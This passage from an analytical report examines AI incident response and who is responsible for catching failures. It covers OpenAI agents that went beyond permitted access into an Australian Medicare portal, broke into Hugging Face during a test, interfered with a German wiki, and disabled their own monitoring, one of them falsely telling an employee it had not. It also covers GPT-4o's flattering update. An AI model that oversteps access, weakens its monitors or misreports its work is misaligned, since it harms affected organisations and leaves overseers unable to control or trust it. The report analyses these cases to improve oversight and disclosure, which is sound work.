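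| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office | 92 |

OpenAI's security team found the incident almost eight weeks late, while looking back over billions of training and test runs. No alert had led the team to it. A security team usually belongs in the second line, so here the second line discovered what the people running the agent had missed.

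By then OpenAI had nothing left to stop. The remaining danger was the weakness in the portal, which still existed on 15 September. Anyone else who found it could have used it. Only Services Australia could repair it, so telling the agency was the most useful thing OpenAI could do, and OpenAI took 29 days to do it. The company had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or other personal information, which may have made the matter seem less urgent, but neither its accounts nor the news reports explain the delay.

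OpenAI then emailed an address that the agency keeps for security tips from the public. The message arrived at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday and stayed unread for almost 36 hours, until staff made their daily check of the inbox. It described a "security vulnerability", so they may well have taken it for an ordinary tip. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email, so the Australian government was also slow to pass on the finding, though less slow than OpenAI.

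Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reports that OpenAI conceded it had bungled its response. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken too long to reveal the incident, but called it constructive and open after it apologised. OpenAI has promised stronger safeguards and help with Australia's cyber defences. A more modest measure would be to list the right contact at each organisation its agents might affect, so that it could at least avoid using the public inbox.

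### An alert that reached the right people

The security team's review followed a more serious incident. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI learned of the break-in only a week later and its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test.

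OpenAI had received earlier warnings. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. On-call staff traced it to the agents and decided the test didn't need to stop. A month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent behave similarly and had also seen agents use the internet without permission.

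These staff received the alert, investigated it, and apparently had the power to end the test, so a responsibility matrix would have shown nothing wrong. Their decision may have been reasonable given the evidence they had. OpenAI hasn't published the rule they were following, and Axios doesn't report whether they knew what the other team had seen. Still, an internal test has no customers waiting, so an unnecessary pause would only have wasted computing time and frustrated the researchers. If the rule had been to stop a test at any sign of agents leaving their permitted area, the staff on call wouldn't have had to make a difficult judgement.

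### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

By 20 October OpenAI had disclosed that two agents doing routine programming work had weakened the systems that watch for misbehaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) dates one incident to 3 October and OpenAI's discovery of the other to 6 October. Neither ABC News nor The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports who noticed the changes, whether an alert fired, or how soon the monitoring was working again.

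Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and had treated ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them, though no person had approved this. The insurer's matrix wouldn't have prevented it, because the agents had the technical access they needed. Preventing it requires keeping the permission to weaken safeguards out of the agent's reach.

One agent also told the employee it was working for that it hadn't removed the monitor. The employee was in much the same position as Société Générale's middle office, which accepted Kerviel's explanations of his own trades. Checking the monitoring settings directly would have given a more reliable answer than the agent could.

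The Korea Times adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI may have missed others. It says it doesn't yet have a "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour. It is trying to make monitoring harder to disable and developing tests of whether its models tend to evade it.

OpenAI disclosed these incidents within about two weeks, compared with the 83 days it took to contact Services Australia. That suggests improvement, but the tasks were different. In October the affected systems were OpenAI's own, and the company didn't have to search through months of old runs or find someone to notify in another country.

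### Where each response broke down

| | GPT-4o update | Claude faults | Medicare portal | Weakened monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Training signals | Servers and software around the models | An agent went beyond its permitted access | Agents altered the monitoring |
| Who noticed first | In-house testers, before release | Users | OpenAI's security team | Unknown |
| Their line | First | None | Probably second | Unknown |
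| Could they stop it? | No | No, but engineers could | No, only the Australian agency could repair the portal | Unknown |
| Time until reversal | About 5 days | From 8 days to more than 6 weeks | At least 88 days | Unknown |
| What the company altered | Behaviour can block a release | Better tests, also on live systems | Safeguards and cooperation with Australia | Protection of the monitors |

The main failure with GPT-4o was that the testers had no authority to stop the release. The tests did not detect flattery, but the testers' doubts did reach the people deciding on the release, who could discount them. If one of the testers had been Accountable for confirming that the model behaved well, as the AI risk specialist at the insurer is for test limits, the update could not have gone out until she was satisfied. She might still have approved it, since she had only an impression to go on and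 the users' ratings were good.

Anthropic's difficulty was mostly that, for weeks, its engineers didn't know which change to reverse. They had the power to reverse changes and used it, so a clearer division of authority would have done little to help. It might have helped to make one person responsible for comparing each jump in complaints with a list of recent changes, including routine ones.

The Medicare case was first a failure to detect the incident and then a failure to report it promptly. Of the 92 days before the prime minister's office heard, 54 passed before OpenAI is known to have recorded the incident, another 29 before it sent the email, and the last 9 inside the Australian government. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay. A matrix row for "notify outsiders whom the system has affected", with a named person and a deadline, would have addressed the second. The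 published matrices discussed earlier have no such row, and neither does the insurer's.

More visible failures also got faster responses. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days because so many people were talking to it. The response to the Claude faults took weeks because most answers were fine, and the agent in the portal went unnoticed for longest because no customer was watching it. These differences could arise even if neither company had better oversight than the other. Internal systems and rare faults therefore need more deliberate checking, since users won't catch what monitoring misses.

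### Who controls the record

Nearly everything known about these failures comes from the companies responsible for them. OpenAI and Anthropic were candid about several mistakes, but they chose which ones to describe. Their accounts of the two failures in 2025 don't mention the board or internal audit, so outsiders cannot tell whether the third line examined either failure, or whether it existed in any useful form. The accounts also don't name the person who approved the GPT-4o release or the person who decided to investigate complaints about Claude.

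The Medicare case shows how much an outside record can add. The Australian documents record the hour the email arrived and how long it sat in the inbox, so the officials' delays are known almost to the minute. Nobody has published comparable documents from inside OpenAI, and what happened there in the 29 days before the email is not publicly known. A careless reader could easily blame the Australian officials because their delays are better documented.

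Companies also decide what counts as reportable. In September 2026 a news report exposed another incident in which OpenAI's agents had interfered with a German wiki. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had considered this an instance of misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) similar to ones it had already shared. OpenAI added that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such cases. Fortune (2026) noted that two members of the US Congress had earlier asked OpenAI whether it knew of incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and that one of them said the company had refused to answer.

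On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports on its models' behaviour over the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that the company was also introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally. The October disclosure suggests that the framework produces results. But the framework is voluntary, and a company that reports more failures will appear to have more of them than one that stays silent. The cases here therefore can't be used to rank OpenAI against Anthropic, or either against developers that have published less.

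Legal duties would make such comparisons fairer, but only if outsiders can see whether companies meet them. Fortune found no American law that required OpenAI to disclose these incidents. The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models between two and 15 days to report an incident, depending on how serious it is. The European Commission confirmed it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki but wouldn't say when, so the public can't check whether the company met the deadline.
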